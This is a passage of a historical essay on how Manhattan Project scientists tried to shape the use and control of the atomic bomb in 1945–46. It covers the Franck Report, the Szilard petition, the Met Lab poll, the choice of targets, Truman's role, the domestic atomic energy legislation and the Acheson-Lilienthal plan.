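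The Franck Report's argument probably reached Stimson, but late and at second hand. Nothing suggests that it reached Truman. Franck and his colleagues heard nothing back, and Rabinowitch recalled a feeling that they were "surrounded by a kind of soundproof wall."

In January 1946 Rabinowitch asked the Army to declassify the report, as part of a campaign for civilian control of atomic energy. The following month the project's censors gave him a list of eight changes, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed the censored version in May. Some of the changes had technical grounds. The censors removed references to thorium and changed "a million times more destructive" to "a thousand", probably because readers could infer a hydrogen bomb from the larger figure. They also replaced the scientists' statement that the decision should not be left to "military tacticians alone" with a reference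 to considerations of military tactics, and Wellerstein suspects they did so out of irritation.

The censors covered one sentence so heavily with ink and typed x's that historians could not read it for decades. Wellerstein deciphered it in 2014 from an original in the National Archives. He believes the scientists wrote that early, unannounced use "might cause other nations to regard us as a nascent Germany," and is unsure only of the word "nascent."

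Wellerstein concludes that the censors acted mostly for political reasons, while Congress and the administration were arguing over who should control atomic energy. The changes he can date were made in 1946, so they probably had no effect on the decision about Japan. They did affect what the first public readers knew about the scientists' objections.

### The panel's answer

The Scientific Panel replied on June 16, after less than a week. *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) was only two pages long. The panel had been asked to comment on the "initial use" of the weapon, a phrase that more or less implied it would be used.

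The panel's first recommendation was that, before using the bomb, the United States should tell Britain, Russia, France and China that it had made considerable progress on atomic weapons and might use them in the current war. It should also invite suggestions on how the countries could cooperate to improve international relations. The panel hoped that giving notice would build some of the trust Franck's group had sought through a demonstration.

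The panel reported that scientists disagreed about how the bomb should be used. Some favored a purely technical demonstration because they hoped to outlaw the weapon. Others favored immediate military use to save American lives, and believed that this would also improve the chances of preventing war in general. The panel's four members leaned toward the second view. They could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war," and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use."

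The panel's response only partly addressed the Franck Report. Von Hippel and Yoshida point out that Franck's group in Chicago wanted to show the bomb to the allies to prepare for international control, whereas the panel considered whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender. The panel also did not discuss the report's other option, which was to postpone any use or demonstration and let the American lead grow.

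The panel ended its reply by saying that scientists had no claim to "special competence in solving the political, social, and military problems" that atomic power raised. Franck's group had said much the same in its preamble. But the panel had just given an opinion on whether a demonstration could end the war, which depended at least as much on Japanese politics and the Japanese army as on physics. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that he and his colleagues "didn't know beans about the military situation." He said they had not known whether the Japanese might surrender for other reasons, or whether an invasion was inevitable.

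The panel would have been more consistent if it had said that it could describe possible demonstrations but could not judge their effect on Tokyo. Instead, four eminent physicists told officials who already intended to use the bomb that there was no good alternative. Their advice probably did more to protect the decision than to shape it, since the committee had reached the same conclusion two weeks earlier.

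On June 21, the Interim Committee reaffirmed that the United States should use the bomb without warning, on a military installation or war plant with other buildings nearby, and "at the earliest opportunity" (Teaching American History, *Minutes of Meetings Held at the White House*, 1945).

The panel had slightly more success with its proposal to inform other governments. The committee recommended that Truman tell Stalin about the project at the coming conference of Allied leaders. The scientists deserve some credit for this, since Harrison told Stimson that many of them wanted Stalin informed, including some who did not support Franck's report. But Stimson and Truman had already discussed telling the Soviets, and the committee dropped much of the panel's idea. The panel had wanted to ask the Soviets for suggestions, but according to *The Franck Report and Its Critics*, Truman was only to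 say that the Americans had a new type of weapon and planned to use it on Japan. At the same meeting, the committee recommended revoking a wartime agreement that required Britain and the United States to get each other's consent before using the bomb against anyone else.

Bard was the only member to change his mind in writing. On June 27 he proposed giving Japan a preliminary warning, so that the United States could keep its reputation as a "great humanitarian nation." Some evidence suggests that he took the proposal to Truman, but Bard later denied that they met about it, and Bernstein notes that the White House appointment logs support his denial.

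### Would a demonstration have worked?

The objections to a demonstration varied in strength, and several applied only to some kinds of demonstration. Stimson wrote after the war that nothing would have been more damaging than a warning or demonstration followed by a dud. This fear was reasonable in June, because nobody had yet exploded an atomic bomb. Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief military aide, assured Truman that the bomb would never go off. After the successful test in New Mexico on July 16, the risk was much smaller for a demonstration on the ground. But the test had not shown that a bomb dropped from an aircraft would explode, so an announced drop near Tokyo might still have failed.

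Byrnes worried that if the United States named a target in Japan in advance, the Japanese would move American prisoners there. That was a good reason not to name one, but it didn't apply to a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island.

The shortage of bombs was a more serious problem. Only two would be available by August, and Groves estimated that ending the war would take two. If the Americans used one in a demonstration and the Japanese ignored it, they would have to wait before they could strike twice in quick succession. They could have avoided this by inviting foreign observers to the already planned test in New Mexico. But that would have meant disclosing the project to the Soviet Union and other governments before anyone knew whether the bomb worked. Stimson and Truman had agreed on June 6 to tell the Soviets only after a successful test.

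The last objection was that Japan's leaders would not be impressed. Von Hippel and Yoshida examine two demonstrations the panel might have considered. The first is a night explosion over Tokyo Bay, which is about 15 kilometers wide, so a blast over the center could have avoided damage on land. But the fireball would have reached peak brightness after about a second and a half and faded to a tenth of that by eight seconds. Few officials would have happened to see it, some of those looking straight at it might have been blinded, and there would have been no ruins to inspect afterward.

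Von Hippel and Yoshida think more highly of the second option, an explosion over forested mountains within 50 kilometers of Tokyo. People in the capital would have seen the flash, and the government could have sent investigators to an area of burned and flattened trees three kilometers across. They think it might have done as much to end the war as the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which are 700 and 950 kilometers from Tokyo.

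Von Hippel and Yoshida's evidence about how Tokyo responded to Hiroshima can support arguments both for and against a demonstration. The Japanese army reported the damage accurately to its leaders, who played it down and reportedly told the cabinet that the explosion might have come from a conventional bomb. The military advised the public that white cloth would protect them from the flash. If those leaders could explain away the destruction of a city, they could surely have explained away damage to a patch of forest. But the attack on the city was also less persuasive than the Interim Committee had expected, and von Hippel and Yoshida side with historians who think the Soviet attack on Japanese-held Manchuria did more to bring about the surrender.

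The panel was probably right that no demonstration was likely to end the war by itself. But a demonstration may still have been worth trying, because the bomb would still have been available if it failed, though the fighting would have continued during the delay. A July poll of Met Lab scientists showed that the idea also had supporters outside Franck's group. According to a dispatch in Papers Past's *Scientists Horrified*, Samuel Allison, who helped direct the New Mexico test, told reporters in September that he had hoped the United States would only demonstrate the bomb, perhaps on an unoccupied island or in Japanese waters.

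The Franck Report's larger hope, that restraint would make international control possible, is even harder to assess. Von Hippel and Yoshida doubt that a demonstration and an offer of control would have prevented the arms race, given Stalin's paranoia. They also doubt that sparing the two cities would have created as strong a taboo against nuclear weapons as the sight of their destruction did. Compton had raised a similar objection in his cover note, and Franck's group had not answered it.

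## The Szilard petition and how the bombing was decided, July and August 1945

By July 1945 Szilard had tried to reach two presidents, argued with Byrnes and helped to write the Franck Report, without success. When the project suddenly banned telephone calls to Los Alamos from Chicago and Oak Ridge, he concluded that a test of the bomb was close. He no longer expected to stop the government from bombing Japanese cities, but he wanted scientists to go on record against it, so he drafted a petition to Truman. *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb* is an account by Howard Gest, who signed as a young chemist at Oak Ridge and searched the National Archives more than forty years later to find out what had happened to the petition.

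In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, Szilard told colleagues at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos that he had left out arguments about expediency because a short petition could not do them justice. He admitted that the petition might have little chance of changing events. But he pointed out that many people blamed individual Germans for not protesting against their government's acts, even though protesters would have risked their lives, while the project's scientists risked only the displeasure of the people in charge.

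### What Szilard softened

In the July 3 draft of *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, Szilard (1945) asked Truman to rule out atomic bombs in the present phase of the war. He allowed for one possible exception, saying the United States might have to re-examine its position if it announced its peace terms and Japan still refused to surrender. He called atomic bombs "primarily a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities." He also pointed out that American aircraft were already attacking Japanese cities with methods Americans had condemned when Germany used them against England.

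Fifty-nine people at the Met Lab signed this draft, but others objected to the wording, so Szilard rewrote it to win broader support. In the final text of July 17, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), he dropped the sentence about annihilating cities and the comparison with German bombing. He now conceded that if Japan refused terms that promised its people a peaceful life, the United States might "find itself forced to resort to the use of atomic bombs."

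Szilard also changed the request. He now asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed terms and Japan had rejected them, and in that case to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. He also argued that the American lead in atomic power carried an "obligation of restraint," and that violating it would make it harder for the United States to bring the new weapons under control after the war. This was close to the Franck Report's argument about trust, so the final petition was less purely moral than Szilard had promised in his cover letter. The concessions increased the number of signatures by only eleven.

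### Who signed

Seventy people, including Szilard, signed the final version in Chicago, according to the full list in the National Archives. Other figures circulate because Compton remembered Szilard telling him 67, and the editors of Szilard's papers counted 68 on the copy he got back in 1957. The physicist Eugene Wigner signed, as did Walter Bartky, who had gone with Szilard to see Byrnes. Many of the other signers were junior chemists, research assistants and biologists. Franck, Seaborg and Rabinowitch did not sign.

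Wigner took a copy to Oak Ridge. The writer Peter Wyden reported that 88 people signed there before the military stopped the petition and a colonel reprimanded Wigner. Gest found only 67 signatures in the archives, on a statement that differed from Szilard's. The 67 signers asked the government to describe and demonstrate the bomb, and give Japan time to consider, before using it "without restriction." They argued that this would make the weapon more effective in the current war and help prevent future ones. Another 18 people signed a petition dated July 13. With the 70 from Chicago, the signatures total about 155.

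The petition failed at Los Alamos, where Szilard's friend Edward Teller decided not to circulate it after talking to Oppenheimer. Wyden wrote that Oppenheimer forbade it, but Gest thinks he only talked Teller out of it. Teller later said he regretted taking the advice, though the historian Martin Sherwin found evidence that Teller had agreed with Oppenheimer all along.

Groves was looking for evidence against Szilard. On July 4, the date on Szilard's cover letter, Groves wrote to Lord Cherwell (family name Lindemann), Churchill's scientific adviser, about a talk Cherwell had had with Szilard in Washington in 1943 (Groves and Lindemann, 1945, *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*). If Szilard had revealed secrets, Groves could have charged him under the Espionage Act. Cherwell replied that Szilard's security had been "good to the point of brusqueness." Szilard had even refused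 to answer a question arising from work at Oxford, where Cherwell had once employed him, because he now worked for the American government.

Officials later compiled two lists of the Chicago signers that labelled each person "Important" or "Not Important" and often noted when the person had left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed Szilard's petition, suspects that officials used the lists to retaliate, which is a reasonable inference from the labels but not proven.

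### The Met Lab poll

While Szilard was collecting signatures, Compton had the chemist Farrington Daniels poll the Met Lab's scientists. Daniels gave the questions to eight section chiefs, who showed them to members of their groups individually, and he destroyed the copies afterward. Each voter put the number of the preferred option in an envelope. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) reports 150 ballots from about two-thirds of the academic staff, excluding the Argonne Laboratory and the Patent Division.

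| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the weapon in the way "most effective in bringing about prompt Japanese surrender" from the military point of view, "at minimum human cost to our armed forces" | 23 | 15% |
| 2. "Give a military demonstration in Japan," then a "renewed opportunity for surrender before full use of the weapon is employed" | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give "an experimental demonstration in this country," with Japanese representatives present, then "a new opportunity for surrender before full use" | 39 | 26% |
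| 4. "Withhold military use of the weapons, but make public experimental demonstration of their effectiveness" | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep "all development of our new weapons" as secret as possible, and "refrain from using them in this war" | 3 | 2% |

Copies of Daniels's report give different dates for the vote. One has "Thursday afternoon, July 18," but July 18 was a Wednesday that year. Others have July 12, which was a Thursday and is almost certainly right. If so, the scientists voted four days before the New Mexico test, without knowing whether the bomb would work.

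The poll's result depends on what the 69 people who chose a "military demonstration in Japan" meant by it. If they meant an attack on a real military target, then they and the 23 who wanted the most effective military use made up 92 of 150, or 61 percent, in favor of using the bomb in combat without a harmless demonstration first. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who ran the Manhattan District under Groves, read the poll this way.

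But the 69 may have meant a display that would frighten the Japanese without destroying a city. Adding them to the 39 who wanted a demonstration in the United States gives 108, or 72 percent, in favor of showing Japan the bomb and offering another chance to surrender. *U.S. News & World Report* used this figure in 1960. Including the 16 who wanted a demonstration but no military use brings the total to 124, or 83 percent.

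Nobody can now establish what the 69 meant, and they may not all have meant the same thing. Even on Nichols's reading, though, they wanted the United States to pause after the first bomb and give Japan a chance to surrender, which the military's orders did not provide for. Only the 23 votes for option 1 clearly supported what the government was about to do.

### Thirteen days to a filing cabinet

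Szilard's colleagues pressed him to send the petition through official channels, and he reluctantly gave it to Compton on July 19. He had sealed it in an envelope and asked that only the person authorized to open the president's mail open it. Compton passed it to Nichols, who forwarded it to Groves on July 25. Groves's office delivered it to Stimson's office on August 1, five days before the attack on Hiroshima.

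Gest believes Groves devised a roundabout route to keep the petition from Truman, but the route looks like the normal chain of command. The week the papers spent with Groves is better evidence of obstruction. Nichols had recommended sending them to the president "with the proper comments," because he thought this would encourage scientists with political ideas to stay within official channels.

Nichols also told Groves that Szilard had provoked "other petitions" and that the papers as a whole generally supported the plans for using the bomb. As evidence, he cited the poll, which he called a poll of "outstanding scientists." The "other petitions" presumably included counter-petitions from scientists who wanted the bomb used promptly. Gest describes no counter-petitions, and the three petitions whose signatures he counted all asked for limits.

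Stimson had returned from Europe by the time the papers arrived, but nothing indicates that he read them. His assistant Harrison put them in a secret file. Captain Gordon Arneson, who took the Interim Committee's minutes, explained in a May 1946 memo that the proper authorities had already settled the question of using the bomb, and that scientists had been able to express their views through the Scientific Panel, which had endorsed direct military use in June. He added that Truman was out of the country. He also described the petition as urging that the bomb "not be used in the present war," leaving out the conditions Szilard had added to win support.

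After the bombings Szilard tried to publish the petition, but Groves had it classified as secret. An officer told Szilard that readers might conclude there had been dissension on the project. The government did not declassify the petition until 1958.

### How scientists shaped the target

The petitioners were trying to influence a decision that other scientists had been shaping for almost two years, mostly without meaning to. *‘The Rules of Civilized Warfare’* (Malloy, 2007) traces the choice of cities as targets to engineering work at Los Alamos. In 1943 the laboratory was designing both underwater bombs for use against ships and bombs that would explode in the air. The underwater versions were harder to build, and nobody was sure how well they would work. That December Oppenheimer recommended postponing them, and the laboratory soon concentrated on an air burst.

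An air burst spreads its blast over a wide area, which wrecks houses and light factories but does much less damage to bunkers or warships. The aircraft also had to drop the bomb from very high up so that it could escape. From 30,000 feet, a crew could be confident of finding and hitting a large city. By May 1944 Captain William Parsons, the naval officer in charge of turning the design into a weapon, was planning to set the height of the explosion to ruin as many "dwellings and factories" as possible.

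Some people at Los Alamos did object to using the bomb in battle. In September 1944 Parsons complained to Groves about "tender souls" who were appalled by the idea, and about proposals to stage a demonstration in an American desert instead. He thought observers would be disappointed because the explosion would not take place "one thousand feet over Times Square." Oppenheimer told Groves that he agreed completely with Parsons.

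The Target Committee, a group of Air Force officers and project scientists, began choosing cities on April 27, 1945. On May 10 and 11 it met in Oppenheimer's office, where he presented the agenda. Atomic Archive's *Summary of Target Committee Meetings* (1945) lists the mathematician John von Neumann, the physicist Norman Ramsey and the British scientist William Penney among those present.

The committee first had to decide how high above the ground the bombs should explode. The scientists based their figures on a blast pressure of 5 pounds per square inch, enough to destroy ordinary houses. The best height also depended on the bomb's power, which nobody knew yet. For the uranium bomb, it was 1,550 feet for an explosion equal to 5,000 tons of TNT and 2,400 feet for one equal to 15,000 tons.

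Exploding too high would reduce the damage more than exploding too low by the same amount. A burst 14 percent above the best height would shrink the damaged area by a quarter, as would a burst 40 percent below it. The scientists therefore decided to assume a fairly weak bomb and set the fuse for a low burst, unless they learned more before the attack.

The committee wanted urban targets more than three miles across that blast could damage effectively and that the Air Force was unlikely to have bombed by August. Its first choice was Kyoto, which had a million inhabitants who were supposedly "more apt to appreciate the significance" of the weapon because the city was an intellectual center. Hiroshima was second, partly because the nearby hills might focus the blast. The committee rejected any small, isolated military target because a bomb that missed it would be wasted.

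On May 28 the committee agreed to ignore the industrial areas, which were scattered around the edges of the cities, and to aim for the center. The scientists in these meetings influenced the content of the plan far more than anyone who signed a petition did, but they used that influence to make the bomb as destructive as possible.

### Kyoto and the order of July 25

Officials above the committee disagreed with its choice of targets. On May 29 General Marshall told Stimson he would prefer to use the bomb first on a purely military target, such as a large naval base. If that did not work, he said, the United States should name several manufacturing areas and warn people to leave. The next day Stimson called in Groves and rejected the committee's targets, Kyoto in particular.

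On May 31 the Interim Committee chose as a target a war plant surrounded by workers' houses, as Conant had suggested. Malloy sees this choice as an attempt at compromise. But the Target Committee had already decided against aiming at factories, and Malloy finds no evidence that Groves told Stimson or Conant. Conant, a scientist on the Interim Committee, thus helped Stimson accept a plan that perhaps neither man fully understood.

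Groves kept trying to get Kyoto back on the target list. On July 21 Harrison cabled Stimson at the Potsdam conference in Germany, asking him to approve it as the first choice, and Stimson refused. Truman agreed with Stimson a few days later. Groves then put Nagasaki on the list in Kyoto's place.

Malloy's *Four Days in May* describes the order of July 25 as the closest thing to a presidential directive on using the bomb. General Thomas Handy, the acting Army chief of staff, sent it to General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the strategic air forces in the Pacific. It authorized Spaatz to drop the first bomb on Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki after about August 3, as soon as the weather allowed. He could then drop more bombs as they became ready, without further approval. Stimson and Marshall approved the order, but no surviving document from the time shows that Truman saw it.

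The airmen picked the exact aiming points themselves. At Hiroshima they chose a T-shaped bridge in the city center because it was easy to recognize. The explosion devastated the center and left the major war plants on the outskirts largely intact.

On August 10, the day after the Nagasaki attack, Groves reported that another bomb could be ready by August 17. Marshall wrote back that nobody was to drop it on Japan "without express authority from the President." Truman told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible, and that he did not like killing "all those kids."

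### Did Truman decide?

*The Most Awful Responsibility* (Wellerstein, 2025) argues that Truman never made the choice he is usually said to have made between invading Japan and using the bomb. When he became president in April, the project was already proceeding on its own, and he left its decisions to the people in charge. Groves later described Truman's role as "noninterference" (quoted in *What You May Not Know About Truman*, Next Big Idea Club's summary of the book).

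On this account, Truman's one real intervention was to support Stimson in keeping Kyoto off the target list, and he misunderstood that choice. *A “purely military” target?* (Wellerstein, 2018) suggests that Stimson presented Kyoto as a civilian city and Hiroshima as a military place, and that Truman took the contrast too literally. On July 25 Truman wrote in his diary that the target would be "a purely military one" and that he had told Stimson to spare women and children. Publishers Weekly's *The Most Awful Responsibility* adds as evidence that Stimson's notes of his briefings never mention telling Truman that civilians would die, and that a sample announcement given to Truman named "Nagasaki Naval Base" as the target.

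Wellerstein also thinks the second bomb surprised Truman. According to *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein’s The Most Awful Responsibility*, Wellerstein treats the halt on August 10 as the moment Truman first fully recognized what he had authorized.

Truman's public statements give this theory uneven support. Wellerstein (2012), in *Editing Truman's Announcement of the Bomb (1945)*, notes that Truman did not write the August 6 announcement, so its wording is little evidence of what he believed. His August 9 radio address, in which he called Hiroshima a military base, is better evidence because he wrote the first draft on the voyage home.

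Malloy had read the same diary differently in 2007. He thinks Truman was troubled by the prospect of killing civilians and deceived himself, helped by target reports that emphasized military industries. A president who wanted to use the bomb quickly had reason not to ask what lay around those industries. The diary entry is almost as consistent with this explanation as with an honest mistake.

A conversation on June 6 is harder to reconcile with Wellerstein's theory. Stimson told Truman he was afraid the Air Force would leave Japan "so thoroughly bombed out" that the new weapon would have no proper background to show its strength. Truman laughed and said he understood. Stimson's remark makes little sense unless the bomb was going to destroy something like a city, although Truman may not have thought it through, or may have forgotten it by late July.

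Truman met Marshall and Stimson separately on July 24 and 25, just as they were approving the order to Spaatz, and most historians assume that they showed it to him. Thomas (2026), in *Q&A*, quotes Wellerstein's reply that historians have often filled gaps in the record with what makes sense in retrospect. Wellerstein admits that some discussions undoubtedly went unrecorded, so the lack of a record cannot prove that Truman was uninformed. Japan's conditional offer to surrender reached Washington on the day of the halt and is another possible explanation for it.

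Reviewers have mostly welcomed Wellerstein's book, which won the 2026 Truman Book Award (Truman Library Institute, *2026 Truman Book Award Winner Revisits Truman and the Bomb*, 2026). Lauder, in *The Burden of the Bomb*, finds the argument about Kyoto strong and connects it to an older idea in political science, that presidents often decide without actually choosing. Wellerstein's claim that Truman never weighed the bombing as a single decision is more secure than his account of what Truman believed about Hiroshima. That account is plausible, but Wellerstein himself calls it only more likely than not.

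### Could the petition have mattered?

The petition failed at the first level of influence, reach, because it never got to Truman. Harrison could have cabled its contents to Potsdam before Stimson and Marshall approved the order, so distance does not explain the failure. He had cabled Potsdam about Kyoto on July 21, two days after Szilard handed over the petition.

If Truman did weigh the alternatives, the petition would probably have changed nothing. Its main condition was a public statement of terms, and Stimson was already urging Truman to tell the Japanese that they could keep their emperor. Truman and Byrnes refused. On July 26 the Allies issued a public ultimatum, the Potsdam Declaration, and Japan did not accept it. Truman could have claimed that the declaration met Szilard's condition, though Szilard might have objected that its terms were not detailed enough because they left out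 the emperor.

The historian Barton Bernstein, whom Gest quotes with approval, thinks the project had too much momentum for a petition to stop it. Secretary of War Henry Stimson could still change the plan in July, when he kept Kyoto off the target list, but he saw the president regularly and could overrule Groves. The petition would have needed a sponsor of that rank.

Had the petition reached Truman, it would have had its best chance of changing his mind if he misunderstood the target, because a few facts might then have been enough. But Szilard had removed the most useful ones. The July 3 draft referred plainly to destroying Japanese cities, while the final version mentioned cities only when it warned of future attacks on the United States and other nations. If Truman thought Hiroshima was a military base, he could have read the whole petition without learning otherwise.

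If Malloy is right that Truman preferred not to know, even the blunter draft might have failed. On August 8, hours before the attack on Nagasaki, Stimson showed Truman photographs of the ruins of Hiroshima. Truman spoke of the terrible responsibility but did not stop the second bombing. According to Wellerstein, he did not know it was about to happen.

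## Civilian and international control, 1945 to 1946

Until August 1945, scientists with objections had to send them through the officials who ran the project. Once Truman announced the bomb, they could write to newspapers, form associations and call on senators. They also had a new audience in Congress, which had to decide who would control atomic energy in peacetime.

The senior scientists first tried to influence policy through their existing role as government advisers. The Interim Committee had asked its Scientific Panel to plan future research, and on August 17 Oppenheimer replied to Stimson on the panel's behalf. Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945), in *Letter from the Scientific Panel of the Interim Committee*, predicted far more effective weapons and no adequate defense against them. They could not promise that the United States would stay ahead, or that staying ahead would protect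 it. Although the same four men had disclaimed any special competence in political problems in June, they now unanimously urged the government to seek whatever international arrangements would make future wars impossible.

Oppenheimer also sent word through Stimson's aide George Harrison that the scientists would rather not work on a hydrogen bomb unless the government ordered it on grounds of national policy. Byrnes, by then secretary of state, was not persuaded, according to the "Notes for Chapter Eight" of *Brotherhood of the Bomb*.

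### The May–Johnson bill

The War Department already had a bill. Kenneth Royall, an Army general, and William Marbury, a department lawyer, had based it largely on a draft by Bush and Conant. The Interim Committee discussed it on July 19, three days after the New Mexico test. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced it on October 3, and Truman asked Congress to pass it quickly.

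The bill would have put all atomic energy, including research, under a commission on which military officers could serve alongside civilians. According to Surf Wiki, Royall and Marbury's draft gave the commissioners indefinite terms and the president only limited power to remove them. The drafters wanted experts to run the program without political interference, but this would also have left elected officials with little control over the people in charge of the bomb. Anyone who broke the security rules could go to prison for ten years and pay a fine, which Garisto (2021), in *December 1945*, gives as $10,000 and Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* gives as $100,000.

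Groves, Bush and Conant testified for the bill. Lawrence, Fermi and Oppenheimer considered it acceptable, although Oppenheimer had misgivings. Oppenheimer (1954), in *J. R. Oppenheimer to K. D. Nichols*, explained that he had endorsed it as an "interim means" of replacing the wartime administration without delay. He had reason to hurry, since Los Alamos could not work properly until Congress settled its future. TIME reported that he gave the bill halfhearted support and told Congress that such total control should not be the "pattern for the future." The senior men had also worked with the officials behind the bill during the war and probably trusted them to use broad powers sensibly.

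Many scientists at the Met Lab and Oak Ridge opposed the bill. They had put up with military control as a wartime necessity, and the bill seemed designed to keep it. They wanted to talk freely about their research again, but under the bill a physicist might face prison for discussing a restricted result with a colleague. Some even talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown, according to TIME's *THE ATOMIC AGE*.

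### The scientists in Washington

The Army had made it easier for scientists to organize by gathering so many of them at a few sites. The Chicago group sent telegrams to Los Alamos, and scientists at Oak Ridge telephoned New York. Scientists argued most fiercely at Los Alamos, where many people were loyal to Oppenheimer. Willy Higinbotham, a physicist there, wrote to Chicago on October 16 that there was "no unanimity of opinion here yet." By the end of the month, scientists at the four main sites had agreed to send representatives to Washington to meet senators three times a week.

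In November the associations that had formed at the sites joined to form the Federation of Atomic Scientists. It soon became the Federation of American Scientists and opened its membership to people who had not worked on the bomb. In December Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted the Franck Report, and the physicist Hyman Goldsmith founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in Chicago. The slogan of the scientists' movement, as historians such as Alice Kimball Smith call it, was "No secret; no defense; world control!" The Franck Report, which was secret, had made the same three points in June. Now scientists could make them publicly, and legislators who had known nothing about the project needed someone to explain it.

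The House Military Affairs Committee took testimony on October 9 and again on October 18. In response to many protests, it began to rewrite the bill. In the Senate, Arthur Vandenberg of Michigan delayed the bill with a parliamentary maneuver. Truman withdrew his support before the end of November. Some supporters of international cooperation would have accepted the bill with amendments. An open letter of November 8 in Engineering and Science Monthly (1945), a Caltech magazine, conceded that the bill might need "substantial modification" but asked that this not prevent prompt action.

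### What Congress passed

Brien McMahon, an ambitious new senator from Connecticut, persuaded the Senate to create a special committee on atomic energy and became its chairman. On December 20 he introduced a replacement for the May–Johnson bill, written with the scientists' help. It gave custody of the weapons to a new commission of full-time civilian members. It was also meant to separate basic scientific information, which researchers could share freely, from related technical information, which the government would control. Groves objected to the weak security provisions, the small military role and the civilian custody of weapons. He also opposed the full-time posts because he thought part-time work would attract more eminent people.

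Early in 1946, news broke of Soviet spying on atomic research in the United States and Canada. According to the classification history published by the Federation of American Scientists, Congress had already struggled to distinguish basic science from technical information, and after the news it was much more interested in control than in openness. Groves persuaded Vandenberg, who had stalled the earlier bill, to propose a military board alongside the commission. The Senate passed the amended bill on June 1 and the House on July 20, and Truman signed it on August 1.

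The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), with five full-time commissioners whom the president could remove for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The AEC would own all fissionable material in the country and nearly all the plants able to produce it in quantity. It could make bombs only with the president's consent, renewed at least once a year. A General Advisory Committee (GAC) of nine civilians would advise it on "scientific and technical matters." Scientists gained a permanent place inside the program, although the law did not give them a role in setting policy.

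The armed forces kept a good deal of influence. The AEC had to consult a Military Liaison Committee of War and Navy Department representatives on anything the committee considered relevant to military uses. The committee could appeal AEC decisions to the secretary of war or the navy, who could take the matter to the president. The head of the AEC's Division of Military Application had to be an active or retired Army or Navy officer. According to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the civilian AEC had custody of almost the whole stockpile under Truman, but the military held nearly every weapon from Eisenhower's presidency onward.

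The scientists lost badly on secrecy. The Act created a new category, "restricted data," which covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material for power. Such information was secret from the start unless the AEC decided to release it. A person who disclosed it in order to injure the United States could face execution or life imprisonment, but only if a jury recommended it. Someone who only had reason to believe that a disclosure would harm the country or help a foreign one could get ten years in prison. The same maximum in the May–Johnson bill had outraged scientists, though the comparison is not exact because the Act reserved these sentences for people who intended or had reason to expect harm to the United States or an advantage to another country. The Act also required the FBI to investigate the "character, associations,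 and loyalty" of people who needed access to restricted data.

The scientists deserve much of the credit for stopping the May–Johnson bill. In early October the president, the Army and the country's best-known physicists all supported it, and without organized opposition it would probably have passed largely in its original form. The scientists came closer to influencing an outcome here than the critics of the bomb had in 1945. They also had help from politicians. Vandenberg was responsible for the delay in the Senate, McMahon wanted to advance his career, and any president had reason to dislike commissioners he could not easily remove.

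The scientists also changed less than the contest between "civilian" and "military" control suggests, because both bills created a commission outside the Army. The campaign affected who could sit on the commission, how far the president could control it, and who would hold the bombs. Its gains on openness depended on Congress feeling secure, and were lost after the spy scandal.

### Why inspection would not be enough

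While Congress argued about domestic control, the State Department needed a plan for international control. In December 1945 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had agreed to set up a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. On January 7, 1946, Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, his under secretary, to work out the American position. Acheson realized his committee needed help from people with more time and technical knowledge, so it recruited a board of consultants.

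David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency, led the board. Three other members, Chester Barnard, Charles Thomas and Harry Winne, came from industry. Oppenheimer was the only physicist and, according to Summerscales's *The Race to Nonproliferation* (2026), the report's main author. The board first met on January 23, visited Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, and finished in mid-March.

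In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) rejected the idea of banning atomic bombs and sending inspectors to enforce the ban. Producing nuclear power and making bombs involve many of the same steps. Both require mining uranium, and both may involve enriching it or making plutonium in reactors. An inspector at a national plant would therefore have to judge whether the owners meant to misuse legal work or were secretly diverting material. This would take a large force of inspectors who knew as much as the plant's own engineers, and few able scientists would want to make a career of policing.

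The consultants proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own and run the dangerous activities, including the world's uranium and thorium mines and the plants that produced material for bombs. Countries could carry on safer work, such as medical research with radioactive substances, under license. This would make inspectors' work much easier, because a government found secretly mining uranium or running an enrichment plant would be in violation whatever purpose it claimed.

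The Authority would also do research, including on atomic explosives, so that its staff would know what a secret program might look like. It would spread its mines and plants among many countries. If a government seized the ones on its territory, the others would know at once and have time to respond before that government could build many bombs.

Some of the plan's technical assumptions were optimistic. The consultants hoped to make reactor fuel hard to use in a bomb by "denaturing" it, which meant mixing in other isotopes. When the press questioned this, Groves convened a group of Manhattan Project scientists. They concluded that denaturing was a useful precaution but not a sufficient safeguard by itself, and the government released their conclusions in the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). The plan also assumed that uranium was rare, but by the 1950s prospectors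 had found so much that controlling the mines no longer looked workable.

In the section of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* on the transition to international control, the consultants acknowledged that the United States would have to share its knowledge and eventually lose nearly all its advantages. They argued that the American monopoly would end anyway and that the plan would only end it sooner.

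### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised Presidents Wilson and Roosevelt, to present the American proposal. Baruch told the UN commission on June 14 that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead." He kept the international authority but added penalties for countries that broke the rules. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council, including the Soviet Union, could normally veto any substantive resolution, but Baruch insisted that no country could veto these penalties. Under his plan the United States would begin to give up its bombs only after the control system was operating.

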